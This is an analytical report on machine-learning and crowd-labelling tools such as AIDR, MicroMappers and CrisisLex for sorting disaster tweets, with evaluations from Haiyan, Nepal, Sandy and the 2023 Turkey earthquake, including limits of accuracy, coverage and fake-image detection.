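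Sorting quality rose with the number of labels. The AUC settled above 0.70 after about 1,000 labels, or about half as many if the program removed duplicates first. In a separate test on a fixed third of the labelled tweets, the AUC reached 0.76 after 2,600 labels. Imran and colleagues compared this approach with purely automatic and purely human sorting. The table also includes an estimate of the labour needed for the whole Joplin collection, assuming three people spend nine seconds each on every labelled tweet.

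| Method | AUC | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on a different disaster | 0.52 to 0.56 | None |
| AIDR with 2,600 labels | 0.76 | About 20 hours |
| People label every tweet | 1.00 | About 1,550 hours |

The comparison is rough. The automatic scores come from tests on Sandy and on a 2013 tornado in Oklahoma, not on Joplin. The human score is perfect by definition, because the team measured everything else against the human labels. The 1,550 hours also amount to only about three hours each for 500 people, so a large crowd could have read all the Joplin tweets during the days when they arrived. The saving matters more in a disaster like Sandy, for which the team had 4.9 million tweets that would have taken nearly 37,000 hours to label.

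An AUC of 0.76 is clearly better than chance, but the classifier still scores an irrelevant tweet above a relevant one in about a quarter of such pairs. The team did not report precision or recall at the threshold a user would work with.

"Informative" is also a very broad category. The first three days of the Joplin collection contained 105,760 tweets, and paid workers judged 69 per cent of a sample informative, so even a perfect classifier would have left about 73,000 to read. To be useful to a rescue team, AIDR would have to pick out narrower categories, which are rarer and harder to learn.

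### How much active learning and removing duplicates helped

Active learning made no significant difference in the Joplin replay. It did somewhat better in *Coordinating Human and Machine Intelligence*, where Imran and colleagues used tweets from Joplin, Sandy and the Oklahoma tornado and tested the classifier on every fifth labelled tweet. With active learning, the AUC passed 0.75 after roughly 600 labels and levelled off sooner than with random selection, though the researchers said the margin was not large. Active learning also hides the classifier's confident mistakes, so this small gain is a weak reason to rely on it alone.

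The same study showed that duplicates can make a classifier look better than it is. If a tweet in the test set is a near copy of one in the training set, the classifier only has to match it to a tweet from its training. On tweets from the day Sandy struck, the AUC was 0.80 with duplicates and 0.72 without. The team collected separate sets of labels for the two conditions, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but the score was higher with duplicates in all five comparisons.

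### When to collect the labels

Labels collected early in a disaster improve the sorting for longer, but later labels reflect what people are talking about by then. Imran and colleagues compared three ways of collecting about 1,500 labels over three stages of a disaster. The first was to collect all of them in the first stage. The other two were to collect 500 in each stage and either keep the old labels or use only the newest.

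For the broad "informative" category, collecting all the labels at the start worked best. The share of informative tweets changed as Sandy went on, from 39 per cent in one stage to 54 per cent in the next, but this did little harm to a classifier trained on the early tweets. But in Joplin and Oklahoma, a classifier trained only on early tweets soon became less accurate at finding donation tweets, and collecting labels in every stage worked better. In Sandy, training a donation classifier only on early tweets was not possible, because fewer than 5 per cent of the donation tweets appeared in the early stages, too few to train a reliable classifier.

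An agency that wants to know about food, water and volunteers therefore has to keep people labelling after the first day. All three disasters were American storms that lasted days, so the tests cannot show how quickly labels would go out of date in a war or a long drought.

### The first hours in Pakistan

AIDR had its first trial in a real disaster after an earthquake struck Pakistan on September 24, 2013, when the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) asked for help. According to the 2014 system paper, the QCRI team started collecting tweets on the evening of September 25. Within a few hours, the Standby Task Force, the volunteer network that had helped with CrisisTracker's pilot, began to label them as informative or not. They labelled about 1,000 tweets in about six hours, and about 200 were informative. The classifier's AUC reached a maximum of 0.80.

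That is a good score for so few examples, and the classifier was learning from live tweets. But the volunteers were much slower than the paper calculations assumed. The team estimated that 500 people can label 1,000 tweets in a minute. At that rate, even if three volunteers read every tweet in Pakistan, the work came to only seven and a half hours, little more than one person's time over the six hours. Progress was limited by how many people were available and how soon they could start, which a faster classifier would not change. By the time the volunteers had finished, at least a day had passed since the earthquake, and people trapped under buildings need help sooner than that.

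AIDR builds a first classifier after about 50 labels, so a user could have had one earlier. Imran and Castillo used AIDR to separate useful tweets about flu from remarks such as "having the flu lol", and found that 200 labels were enough for an AUC of about 0.75. But one of them had assigned all the labels himself, which avoided disagreements between volunteers and confusion about what the categories meant.

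AIDR's quality score means little at this early stage. With 50 labels, the test set holds about ten tweets. If one in five tweets is informative, as in Pakistan, the test set has two informative tweets and eight others, which make 16 pairs. Each misordered pair lowers the AUC by 0.06, so a user would have no good reason to think a classifier that scored 0.88 was better than one that scored 0.75.

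### Rare categories

A classifier takes far longer to learn a category that few tweets belong to. If 2 per cent of tweets ask for rescue, volunteers labelling a random sample would have to go through about 2,500 tweets to collect 50 requests, which is nearly 19 hours of work if three people label each tweet. Active learning does not solve this problem at the start, because a classifier trained on only one rescue request has little basis for selecting which tweets volunteers should label next.

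Volunteers also make more mistakes when a category rarely appears. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which paid workers labelled short sequences of tweets from three hurricanes in 2017. The category of interest, reports about affected people, appeared twice near the beginning and once at the very end. The researchers rotated the three tweets through these positions so that no position always had the hardest one. Of 44 workers, 32 per cent mislabelled the first of these tweets, 18 per cent the second and 48 per cent the last. Among 38 other workers, who saw the category at more even intervals, the error rates were 13, 25 and 18 per cent.

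The workers had evidently understood the category, since most got it right early on, but many did not think of it after a long run of other tweets. The experiment was small and used short sequences, but if the effect holds over hours of labelling, volunteers would be most likely to miss the tweets that the classifier most needs as examples.

Pandey and colleagues proposed that the program sometimes skip tweets from a very common category so that volunteers see rarer ones more often. In simulations, this improved the classifier's AUC. But the simulated volunteers forgot categories according to a formula much like the one behind the proposed method, so the simulations show only that the method would work if real people forget in the same way. A simpler remedy would be to show volunteers an example of each rare category every few minutes.

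### What volunteers cannot tell from a distance

Taking the majority of three answers corrects a careless click, but not a mistake that all three people make for the same reason. The Haitian volunteers of Mission 4636 knew that "Kafou" was a place. Three people who had never heard of it might all decide that a message from there gave no location, and the classifier would be trained on their wrong answer. The team's earlier labelling project had a similar limit. It counted paid workers as reliable if their answers to a set of test questions matched those of the researchers, who were not in the disaster either.

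Language made this worse in the storm experiments. The paid workers labeled tweets that were not in English "other", a category the researchers then merged with "not informative". A tweet asking for water in Spanish during Sandy would therefore have been an example of a tweet to ignore, and a classifier trained on such examples could learn to treat common Spanish words as a sign of irrelevance. Each AIDR classifier works in only one language, but a Spanish speaker can create a separate one for Spanish tweets, as Meier noted on iRevolutions. Each classifier needs its own labels from people who can read its language, who may be hard to find in the first hours.

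### Categories that overlap or arrive late

Users of AIDR have to choose the categories before they know what people will need. If they choose only a few, many tweets fit none of them. *A Robust Framework for Classifying Evolving Document Streams in an Expert-Machine-Crowd Setting* (Imran, Chawla and Castillo, 2016) puts the usual share of such "miscellaneous" tweets at 10 to 30 per cent. In the eight crises it covers, the share ranged from 18 per cent in the 2013 floods in Alberta, Canada, to 46 per cent after a train crash in New York, and was often above the usual range. An unexpected need, such as a shortage of one particular medicine, would probably end up among these tweets. If users choose too many categories, volunteers cannot tell them apart, and some give up.

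The workers made mistakes even with five categories. One person in the Alberta floods tweeted that the electricity was off and the food in the fridge would spoil. The workers labelled the tweet "sympathy and emotional support", perhaps because it sounded rueful. An agency looking for power cuts would have wanted it under infrastructure.

The researchers tried to handle both new needs and wrong labels with one algorithm, which they called COD-Means. It builds on *k-means*, a common clustering method that puts each message in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. COD-Means also penalises groupings that separate tweets already given the same label or combine tweets with different labels. Miscellaneous tweets can go into any group, including extra groups that may turn out to be new categories. An expert reviews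 these groups and decides which to add. In each group, the algorithm also sets aside the tweets farthest from the centre as possible labelling errors.

Classifiers scored much higher after this cleaning. For damage to infrastructure after the Boston Marathon bombing, a random forest's AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.96. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers took both the training and the test tweets from the cleaned data. The cleaning had removed tweets that did not resemble the rest of their category, so the classifiers were not tested on them. Cleaning did not help in every case. For donations after the New York train crash, the random forest's AUC was 0.49 both before and after.

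An unusual tweet is not always mislabelled. The first report that a hospital's generator has failed may be unlike every other tweet about infrastructure, and COD-Means could set it aside as an error. In their experiments, the researchers had paid workers check the tweets it picked out. In a disaster, someone would have to do the same before deleting anything, which would add to the work of the volunteers whose time AIDR was meant to save.

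## AIDR in use by the United Nations and volunteers

Six weeks after the trial in Pakistan, OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, asked for help with a far larger disaster, Typhoon Haiyan (called Yolanda in the Philippines). The typhoon struck on November 8, 2013, killed more than 6,000 people and displaced over 4 million. OCHA made similar requests for Typhoon Hagupit in 2014 and the Nepal earthquake in 2015. Each time, AIDR collected tweets, volunteers sorted them, and OCHA received the results. There is much less evidence that any aid agency acted differently because of them.

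### Typhoon Haiyan

OCHA had tried this kind of help before. After Typhoon Pablo in December 2012, volunteers analysed 20,000 tweets in ten hours, and their data became the basis of the official UN crisis map, according to The Irish Times' *How data gathering has helped in Nepal*. For Haiyan, OCHA and the Philippine Red Cross gave ten volunteer organisations their tasks the day before landfall, according to Scientific American's *Crowdsourcing Goes Mainstream in Typhoon Haiyan Response*. Some drew maps, and the Standby Task Force took on social media.

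According to the United Nations (2016), the Task Force launched AIDR to gather the tweets and then passed them to MicroMappers, a website where anyone could label them. Patrick Meier explained on iRevolutions that AIDR was still under development, and that the team ran it alongside another program, Twitris, to collect tweets and remove irrelevant and repeated ones. MicroMappers required no account or training. Volunteers saw one tweet at a time with a list of categories. Three volunteers labelled each tweet, and if their labels matched, the tweet went to the UN. On another page, volunteers rated the damage in photographs as severe, mild or none.

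After five days Meier published preliminary totals on iRevolutions:

| Stage | Tweets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Collected in the first 48 hours | 230,000 | not given |
| Left after automatic filtering | 55,000 | not given |
| Labelled by volunteers | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Relevant, with volunteers in agreement | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| Placed on the map | 600 | 180 |

About one collected tweet in 380 reached the map. The volunteers made some 105,000 clicks. Meier estimated three seconds a click, which comes to about 88 hours of work, or nearly seven minutes for each item on the map. The totals are rough. In his running updates on iRevolutions, Meier had reported that volunteers finished all 35,175 of Friday's filtered tweets and most of Saturday's 28,202, far more than 30,000.

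The web server crashed twice and slowed to a stop at least a dozen times. Finding locations also delayed the work, because the volunteers' tool for marking tweets on a map was not ready. Many tweets contained little useful information. One volunteer who labelled 100 in an hour found one request for help, three reports of damaged infrastructure and one of displaced people. The hardest-hit areas had lost their phone networks, and the number of relevant tweets fell by 18.7 per cent on the day after landfall.

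The response to Typhoon Haiyan was mainly a test of how AIDR collected and filtered tweets. Meier mentioned classifiers for urgent needs and offers of help but published no results for them. People had labelled the tweets that OCHA received.

### What OCHA needed

Meier saw the response as an advance on Haiti, where volunteers had sent out whatever they thought might be useful. This time, he wrote, they were answering "clearly articulated information needs". For *Integrating Social Media Communications into the Rapid Assessment of Sudden Onset Disasters*, his QCRI colleagues Vieweg, Castillo and Imran interviewed four OCHA staff about how well this had worked and examined OCHA's reports on the typhoon. The sample was small, but the critical answers are more believable because the researchers had an interest in the tools' success.

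In the first 48 hours after a disaster, OCHA writes a Situation Analysis. It sets out how severe the crisis is, what people need most and how much the government can do. A fuller assessment, based partly on interviews in the affected area, follows two weeks later. OCHA organises needs by region and by *cluster*. Each of the 11 clusters is a group of aid organisations that work in one sector, such as health, shelter or food.

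The volunteers instead gave OCHA a list of labelled tweets. A tweet such as "No clean water in Ormoc since Friday" would appear as one row, labelled "community needs". To use it, OCHA staff would have to assign it to the Eastern Visayas region and the water cluster, group it with similar tweets from there, and decide whether together they pointed to a shortage.

OCHA received 3,678 labelled tweets. The official who wrote the Situation Analysis looked through them with colleagues and thought 200 to 300 were relevant. Even at five seconds a tweet, reading the list would take about five hours, and the staff had little time to spare. They were not sure they had learned anything new, and felt that "the time investment was too high". The published analysis included about a page on social media, with a general map but nothing about what any tweet said. Vieweg and colleagues found no sign in OCHA's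 later reports that it had learned more from social media about damage, needs or aid.

The work was also late. OCHA released the analysis on November 10. That evening, Geneva time, volunteers were still going through Saturday's tweets, and they did not start on the photographs until the next day.

Another official pointed out that OCHA does not respond to individual requests. If its staff see a tweet about a trapped family, they cannot act on it, even if it is true. A report that a rescue crew could act on was therefore one data point in an overview for OCHA. The same official said that it was hard to convince UN management of the value of social media, which management expected to be largely false, and that true reports soon go out of date.

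Vieweg and colleagues then produced the kind of overview that OCHA wanted, using 2.3 million tweets from the typhoon. A first classifier picked out informative tweets, with an AUC of 0.89. A second assigned them to clusters, two pairs of which the researchers had merged. It had learned from 2,000 tweets that paid workers had labelled. Here are four of the clusters:

| Cluster | In the workers' 2,000 tweets | Classifier, to November 10 | Classifier, November 10–13 |
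|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 57 | 1,008 | 2,487 |
| Education and child welfare | 50 | 18,076 | 22,198 |
| Food and nutrition | 54 | 4,712 | 39,448 |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | 31 | 1,210 | 82,568 |

OCHA staff liked the results. One said that they would add such data to the internal one-page summary and the Situation Analysis, where the most discussed topics could serve as a proxy for the most urgent needs. But the counts may not be accurate enough for that. The workers found slightly more tweets about health than about education, while the second classifier found 18 times as many about education as about health. The workers saw only tweets that the first classifier had rated informative with high confidence, so the proportions need not match exactly, but such a large gap suggests that the second classifier often put tweets in the wrong cluster. Its count for water rose 68-fold between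 the two periods. The need for water may well have grown, or the classifier may have mislabelled tweets about some new topic as being about water. The workers had labelled tweets only from the first period, so there was no way to check.

The number of tweets was also a poor guide to where help was needed. More came from the capital region and neighbouring CALABARZON, which were not among the worst-hit areas, than from Bicol, where the typhoon affected over half a million people. The official who wrote the Situation Analysis later travelled to the Philippines and noticed the same bias towards cities when comparing the tweets with interviews. Meier summarised the study on iRevolutions, quoting the staff's praise for the new analysis but leaving out their complaint about the time the original tweets had taken.

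One aid worker, Sheena Opulencia, who managed information on water and sanitation for ACF International in Manila, told The World (2013) that she had used the data to identify power cuts, because places without electricity almost certainly had no water either. She had helped to label the tweets but had not built the tool. She did not say that ACF had sent staff or supplies to any particular place as a result. Meier reported that OCHA was sharing the results widely with its field teams, but that doesn't show what the teams did with them.

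### Typhoon Hagupit

When Typhoon Hagupit (Ruby) approached the Philippines in December 2014, OCHA asked for tweets in three categories: requests for help, infrastructure damage and aid provided. It also asked for pictures of damage. The Standby Task Force mobilised as early as December 5, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site that put the volunteers' reports on its own public map.

Meier reported on iRevolutions that some 700 people took part over 72 hours, a record for MicroMappers, and made close to 100,000 clicks. About 50,000 of those clicks labelled tweets. Each tweet took at least three clicks, so the volunteers read at most about 17,000 tweets. AIDR collected 625,976 tweets between December 3 and 16 (Imran, Mitra and Castillo, 2016, *Twitter as a Lifeline*), so people read less than 3 per cent of the collection.

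Volunteers could now mark locations in MicroMappers itself, and 35 mapping specialists from the group GISCorps helped mark them, according to Digital Humanitarian Network's *Philippines Typhoon Ruby (Archive)*. Fewer than 5 per cent of the tweets from the first 72 hours fell into OCHA's three categories. More than 20 per cent contained other useful information, which the team left off the map but reviewed in its analysis for the UN.

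The head of the UN's information management unit in the Philippines thanked the volunteers for "their invaluable contribution". In the same message, the official said the typhoon had done less damage than expected and the emergency had quickly wound down. The tools worked better than they had during Haiyan, but there were fewer decisions for them to influence.

### The Nepal earthquake

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Nepal on April 25, 2015. Meier told Gulf Times, in *High tech help in earthquake relief*, that the UN had asked for AIDR and MicroMappers within 24 hours. OCHA's partners had used the same tools a few weeks earlier for Cyclone Pam in Vanuatu. According to Imran, Mitra and Castillo, AIDR had collected 4.2 million English-language tweets by May 19.

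Accounts of the volunteers' work differ widely. The Gulf Times article reported 2,800 volunteers and more than 300,000 tweets, while The Irish Times reported 55,000 text items and 234,727 images. Some of these figures are probably counts of clicks, with several clicks for each item. Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Supporting decisions in crisis response* reported more than 2,300 contributors, most of them in northern parts of the world. It described a final product of 410 images and 219 text items with locations, or about one text item for every 19,000 tweets collected.

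The Standby Task Force gave this information to more than 250 aid organisations, along with a 200-page list of the agencies in Nepal, their locations and their activities. The list may have been more useful. GBH's *Virtual Volunteers Use Twitter and Facebook to Make Maps of Nepal* (2015) reported that arriving agencies lacked information even about one another. Melissa Elliott, a board member of the Task Force, called these early reports of who was doing what and where "crucial". Volunteers compiled them partly from aid workers' tweets. These are easier to find and check than a plea from an unknown person because they name the organisation and usually the place.

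Meier said that relief agencies had maps of the worst damage before they landed in Kathmandu. Volunteers writing for TechChange named Doctors Without Borders among the organisations that had used the data. Neither account describes a decision that depended on the data. In a report carried by Okay.ng, Elliott said some aid groups were getting so much digital data, spread over dozens of maps, that they gave up on it and said they were going back to paper. The Task Force responded by sending its information to a single map run by Kathmandu Living Labs, a Nepali group.

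In the most specific account of a benefit, Gulf Times reported that MicroMappers volunteers had found a tweet from a Nepali doctor whose hospital was running low on supplies, and that online volunteers had contacted the doctor and sent equipment. The newspaper called the evidence anecdotal and gave no name, date or hospital. Unlike OCHA, volunteers can respond to one person's request.

In a separate project in Nepal, ACAPS (2015), an organisation that assesses humanitarian needs, monitored social and national media and produced a report every two weeks from June 17 to August 14. OCHA asked ACAPS to limit the reports' distribution, so outsiders had little chance to judge how useful they were. According to Social Science in Action's *Lessons learned social media monitoring during humanitarian crises*, the monitoring was mainly useful for following public reactions to news reports and noticing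 when people moved on to new topics, such as from relief to reconstruction. A relief agency can use such information even when it is several days old.

### Text messages and photographs

QCRI later changed AIDR's full name to Artificial Intelligence for *Digital* Response, and the team extended the system beyond tweets. In Zambia, UNICEF, the UN children's fund, ran a free text-message service called U-Report, through which about 90,000 people could ask counsellors about HIV and sexual health. Staff read each message and sent it to the right team, but by then more messages were arriving than they could handle.

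Imran, Meier and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Digital Health by Automatic Classification of Short Messages*, adapted AIDR to sort the messages into eight categories, such as "symptoms", "testing" and "treatment". UNICEF experts who would use the results labelled the training messages. After 740 labels, the classifier's AUC was 0.82. The team tested it on 60,000 stored messages, replayed as if they were arriving live. The test shows that AIDR could sort such messages, but it did not measure whether people in Zambia got answers sooner.

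UNICEF was satisfied overall, but found that the system worked well only when a message dealt with one topic, because the classifier had to choose a single category. People's questions often cover more than one. In the article's example, someone asked whether an untreated sexually transmitted infection could lead to HIV. The experts put the question under "treatment", though "transmission" would also have been reasonable. UNICEF asked for a version that could assign several categories to one message, as Caragea and colleagues' system for the Haiti messages did.

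During Haiyan, one MicroMappers volunteer rated 100 images in ten minutes and found six that showed damage. The same pictures kept coming up, including a screenshot that had nothing to do with the typhoon. *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (2020) describes a later system that automatically removed duplicate and irrelevant pictures before checking the rest for damage. The Qatar team ran it for 13 days during Hurricane Dorian in 2019 with a volunteer emergency response team from Montgomery County, Maryland, and collected about 280,000 images. The volunteers checked samples as the hurricane progressed, judging first whether a picture showed damage and then how severe it was. According to the paper, aid organisations need such an assessment within 48 to 72 hours. Software can meet that deadline more easily than a crowd can, provided that people post pictures from the damaged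 places.

### What has replaced AIDR

It is unclear whether AIDR still runs. For *Behaviour in social media for floods and heat waves in disaster response*, Ponce-López and Spataru (2022) of University College London used it in 2020 to collect tweets about British floods and heat waves, which they classified with other software. AIDR's developers have since moved to a different method. In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2026) describe their work on the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and do not mention AIDR.

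The team worked with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and processed 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images within a month of the earthquake. To sort the roughly 2 million tweets that mentioned a province or district, the researchers used Mistral-NeMo, a large language model. It classifies messages from written instructions, so nobody has to label examples to train it. This removes the step that had taken volunteers six hours in Pakistan. The researchers still needed labels to measure the results, and used 500 randomly chosen tweets:

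| Category | Keyword search: precision | Keyword search: recall | Language model: precision | Language model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for help | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Missing people | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Shelter requests or offers | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

With short instructions, the model found far more than the keywords did, but it still missed about half of the general requests for help, and nearly half of the tweets it flagged as reports of missing people were something else. When the researchers added a description of each category to the instructions, recall for help requests fell to 0.23.

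The results went into maps showing how many people in each district were asking for help or shelter. These maps were much closer to what OCHA's staff had wanted after Haiyan than a list of tweets. Al-Emadi and colleagues, who include two UNDP employees, write that the maps helped UNDP and other responders assess needs more quickly. But Mistral-NeMo came out in 2024, so nobody could have used maps made with it in the weeks after the earthquake. Any maps of help requests that UNDP received then must have been made with another method, such as the keyword search, which found only a quarter of the requests in the test.

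## Hurricane Sandy in 2012: people missing from the data and false pictures

A classifier can sort only the posts it receives, and it cannot check whether they are true. Both limits mattered during Hurricane Sandy, which reached the New Jersey coast on October 29, 2012. The storm damaged or destroyed 650,000 buildings and left more than 8.5 million people without power, some for weeks. People tweeted about it in enormous numbers, but those with no power or phone signal could not. Thousands of users also shared fake photographs, including some of sharks in flooded streets.

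### Did the tweets come from the damaged places?

In *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy*, Shelton, Poorthuis and colleagues (2014) mapped tweets that carried coordinates. About 30 per cent of such tweets about Sandy in the United States came from the New York metropolitan area, one of the hardest-hit regions, which has roughly 6 per cent of the country's population. But nearly 20 million people live there, so the figure cannot show whether people in a particular flooded neighbourhood were tweeting. The researchers argued for combining such counts with other methods, because the places with the most tweets are only part of the geography of Twitter.

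In *Nowcasting Disaster Damage* (2015), Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues started with 52.55 million messages containing words such as "sandy", "storm" or "power" and mapped 9.7 million of them. For each postal area in New Jersey, they compared the number of storm-related messages per resident with the damage per resident, measured by insurance claims and FEMA grants to households.

Areas with more damage did tweet more. For messages sent between October 31 and November 12, the correlation was close to 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was about as strong across 34 counties in New Jersey and New York. The researchers also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret:

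tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

For the postal areas, tau was 0.32. Ignoring ties, this means that the more damaged area tweeted more in 66 per cent of pairs. An official who used tweets to decide which of two areas to inspect first would do better than by tossing a coin, but would still choose wrongly about a third of the time.

The relationship between tweets and damage was weakest on the day the storm struck. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues suggest that news coverage had people everywhere tweeting about Sandy that day, and only people in the damaged places kept tweeting about it afterwards. Another possible reason is that some of the worst-hit places had lost power or phone service. The study's daily figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they leave out areas with no messages. Its damage totals also leave out power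 cuts, which the researchers could not express in money, and losses that nobody claimed for. If poorer people tweet less and have less insurance, tweets will match the recorded damage better than the actual hardship.

The choice of damage measure matters in other storms too. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction* compares tweets about infrastructure during Hurricane Harvey in 2017 with flood depth and with damage per person. Across 36 counties, damage per person tended to be lower where flooding was deeper (a correlation of −0.47), so a tweet count that closely followed one measure would have been a poor guide to the other.

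### Why a damaged place may be silent

Better sorting cannot recover reports that people never posted. Suppose two districts have the same amount of damage, but most people in district A still have power and many use Twitter, while most in district B have lost power and few use Twitter. People in district B would probably post fewer reports of the damage.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
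| People with damage to report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, people with power and a phone signal | 900 | 300 |
| Of these, people who tweet about the damage | 180 | 15 |
| Tweets found by a classifier with a recall of 0.80 | 144 | 12 |

On a map of the classifier's results, district A seems to have 12 times as much damage as district B. A perfect classifier would find 180 tweets in A and 15 in B, which is the same ratio.

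People who have lost power may post once it returns, but people without an account still won't, so an agency has to reach them by phone or on foot. Tweets about blackouts do not show where either group lives. iRevolutions' *Using Twitter to Map Blackouts During Hurricane Sandy* (2013) describes an animated map that shaded each region by its number of tweets about losing power. The map begins on the evening of October 28, when most of these tweets were jokes about a blackout that might come. After landfall, a region might have been pale because it had power or because nobody there could tweet. An official would need other information, such as the power company's records, to tell which.

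Other people tweet but do not appear on a map. Only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of the messages Kryvasheyeu and colleagues collected carried coordinates. Using the addresses in users' profiles, they raised the share they could locate to about 18 per cent. But a profile usually lists where someone lives, and they may be somewhere else after an evacuation.

Searching in only one language also misses reports. An article archived by News Sniffer describes researchers who collected tweets containing "flood" and "flooding" during Sandy and had at first hoped to compare English with Spanish. Their search would have missed a resident's tweet that used "inundación" instead.

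Even a public tweet in English may contain none of the words in a search. Analysts at the US Department of Health and Human Services ran into this problem during Sandy, as Harris Smith, Bennett and Livinski (2014), in *Evolution of a Search*, explain. For the first two weeks they watched Twitter for 16 hours a day, starting with simple searches such as:

(Sandy OR hurricane) AND hospital

As the days passed, people stopped naming the storm and stated only their problem, since everyone knew the cause. The analysts therefore searched for place names such as "Brooklyn" instead of the storm's name. They excluded the words "hero" and "babies" because stories about nurses evacuating babies had filled the results of the hospital search. Excluding these words made the results manageable, but it would also have hidden a call for help from a hospital that still had babies to move.

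Harris Smith and colleagues warn against narrow searches with this example: "NYU Hospital is without power. Don't think their backup gen. is working". A search that also required "generator" or "lost power" would miss this message. The simple search above would miss it too, because the message mentions neither Sandy nor a hurricane.

The monitoring still produced useful information. On the evening of October 29, the hospital search found tweets saying that Bellevue Hospital in New York was running on emergency generators. The analysts then searched for "Bellevue" and learned that the generators were failing and the basement was flooding, nearly two days before the last 500 patients left. The department also followed a list of local officials, journalists and news outlets, which had 77 accounts by the end. On November 6, a newspaper on the list reported an outbreak of norovirus, a stomach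 infection, at a shelter for evacuees, and the department's field staff took more precautions. Few agencies have documented such a direct link between a tweet and a decision, though this account comes from people involved in the monitoring.

### CrisisLex: searching with more words

Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *CrisisLex*, measured how much a keyword search misses. For six disasters, including Sandy, they gathered tweets with coordinates in the affected area, regardless of wording. Paid workers marked those about the disaster, and the researchers checked how many of these contained keywords experts had chosen. For Sandy the keywords were "hurricane", "hurricane sandy", "frankenstorm" and "#sandy". Their recall was 0.39, so about six in ten relevant tweets contained none of them. Across the six disasters, keyword searches also returned more tweets from news organisations and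 fewer from eyewitnesses than the location-based collections did.

To find more of these tweets, the researchers built a lexicon, a list of words and two-word phrases that people tend to use in any disaster. It has at most 400 entries, because Twitter's API accepted no more. A program scores each term by how strongly it separates relevant tweets from irrelevant ones in past disasters, and some versions also take into account how common the term is. A term that was useful in several disasters is more likely to be useful in the next one, so the program adjusts the score:

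final score = average score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−n/2))

Here n is the number of disasters in which the term appeared often enough to count. The multiplier is 0.62 for a term from one disaster and 0.92 for a term from five. To save space, the program can also drop a term that mostly occurs in the same tweets as a higher-scoring one.

When a new disaster begins, the program searches with this general list. After three hours it adds the hashtags that appear most often in the tweets it has found. During the 2013 floods in Alberta, for example, it might have added #yycflood, which uses the airport code for Calgary. This step is called pseudo-relevance feedback because the program treats the tweets it has found as relevant without anyone checking them.

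Olteanu and colleagues built the lexicon from five of the disasters, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each disaster. These are the average results for the experts' keywords alone and for two searches that combined them with a lexicon and new hashtags:

| Search | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' keywords | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Keywords and a cautious lexicon | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
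| Keywords and a broad lexicon | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

At these rates, if people in an area post 1,000 relevant tweets, the keyword search finds about 325 of them, along with some 55 irrelevant ones. The broad search finds about 735, along with roughly 1,000 irrelevant ones. Each additional relevant tweet therefore comes with a little over two irrelevant ones. That seems worthwhile, because a classifier can later remove irrelevant tweets but cannot recover relevant ones that the search missed.

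The trade-off would be worse in practice. The researchers tested the searches on tweets from the affected areas, where about one in eight concerned the disaster. The share is far smaller on Twitter as a whole, so precision would fall. A very broad search could even lose useful tweets, because Twitter delivered only a random sample of the matches when a search matched more than 1 per cent of all tweets.

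The lexicon also does not help people who cannot post or who write in a language other than English. Before the labelling, the team discarded tweets that did not seem to be in English and those with fewer than five words, so a tweet reading "Our roof is gone" would have been excluded.

### The fake photographs

In *Faking Sandy* (2013), Gupta, Lamba and colleagues studied false reports in nearly 1.8 million tweets about the hurricane. They used a list from the Guardian and other articles to identify eight fake pictures. They found 10,350 tweets from 10,215 users that linked to one of these pictures, and 5,767 tweets that linked to pictures known to be real.

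These counts cover only pictures that journalists had already checked, so they do not show that most Sandy pictures were fake. A later team, led by Christina Boididou, found 10,757 tweets with known fakes among 343,939 Sandy tweets with images, or about 3 per cent. The first study may also have counted tweets warning that a picture was fake. The Conversation's *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media* describes users racing to debunk the fakes, and Gupta and colleagues do not say that they removed such tweets.

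About 86 per cent of the tweets with fake pictures were retweets, and 30 users accounted for 90 per cent of the retweeting. The pictures had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before they suddenly spread. Only 11 per cent of the retweets passed between people connected as followers, so most users probably found the pictures through searches or trending topics. This is encouraging for anyone trying to stop a fake, because there were hours to act and only a few accounts to watch.

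Gupta and colleagues then trained a decision tree to tell tweets with fake pictures from tweets with real ones without examining the pictures. It was right 97 per cent of the time when it used features of the tweet, such as its length, its exclamation marks and how often people had retweeted it. When it used only features of the user, such as the number of followers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing.

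The 97 per cent is probably misleading, as the researchers suspected. Most of the tweets were retweets, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so the tree could score well by recognising copies of a popular shark tweet. Duplicates had inflated AIDR's scores in much the same way.

Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges of Computational Verification in Social Multimedia*, tried to reproduce the result with much the same features. They then made the test harder in two steps. First they kept the pictures in the test set out of the training set. Then they trained the classifier on Sandy and tested it on pictures of supposed suspects in the Boston Marathon bombing. The table gives the best accuracy in each test:

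| Study | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Sandy, tweets divided at random | 97.7% |
| Boididou and colleagues | Sandy, tweets divided at random | 81.4% |
| Boididou and colleagues | Sandy, different pictures in training and test sets | 75.3% |
| Boididou and colleagues | Trained on Sandy, tested on Boston | 58.8% |

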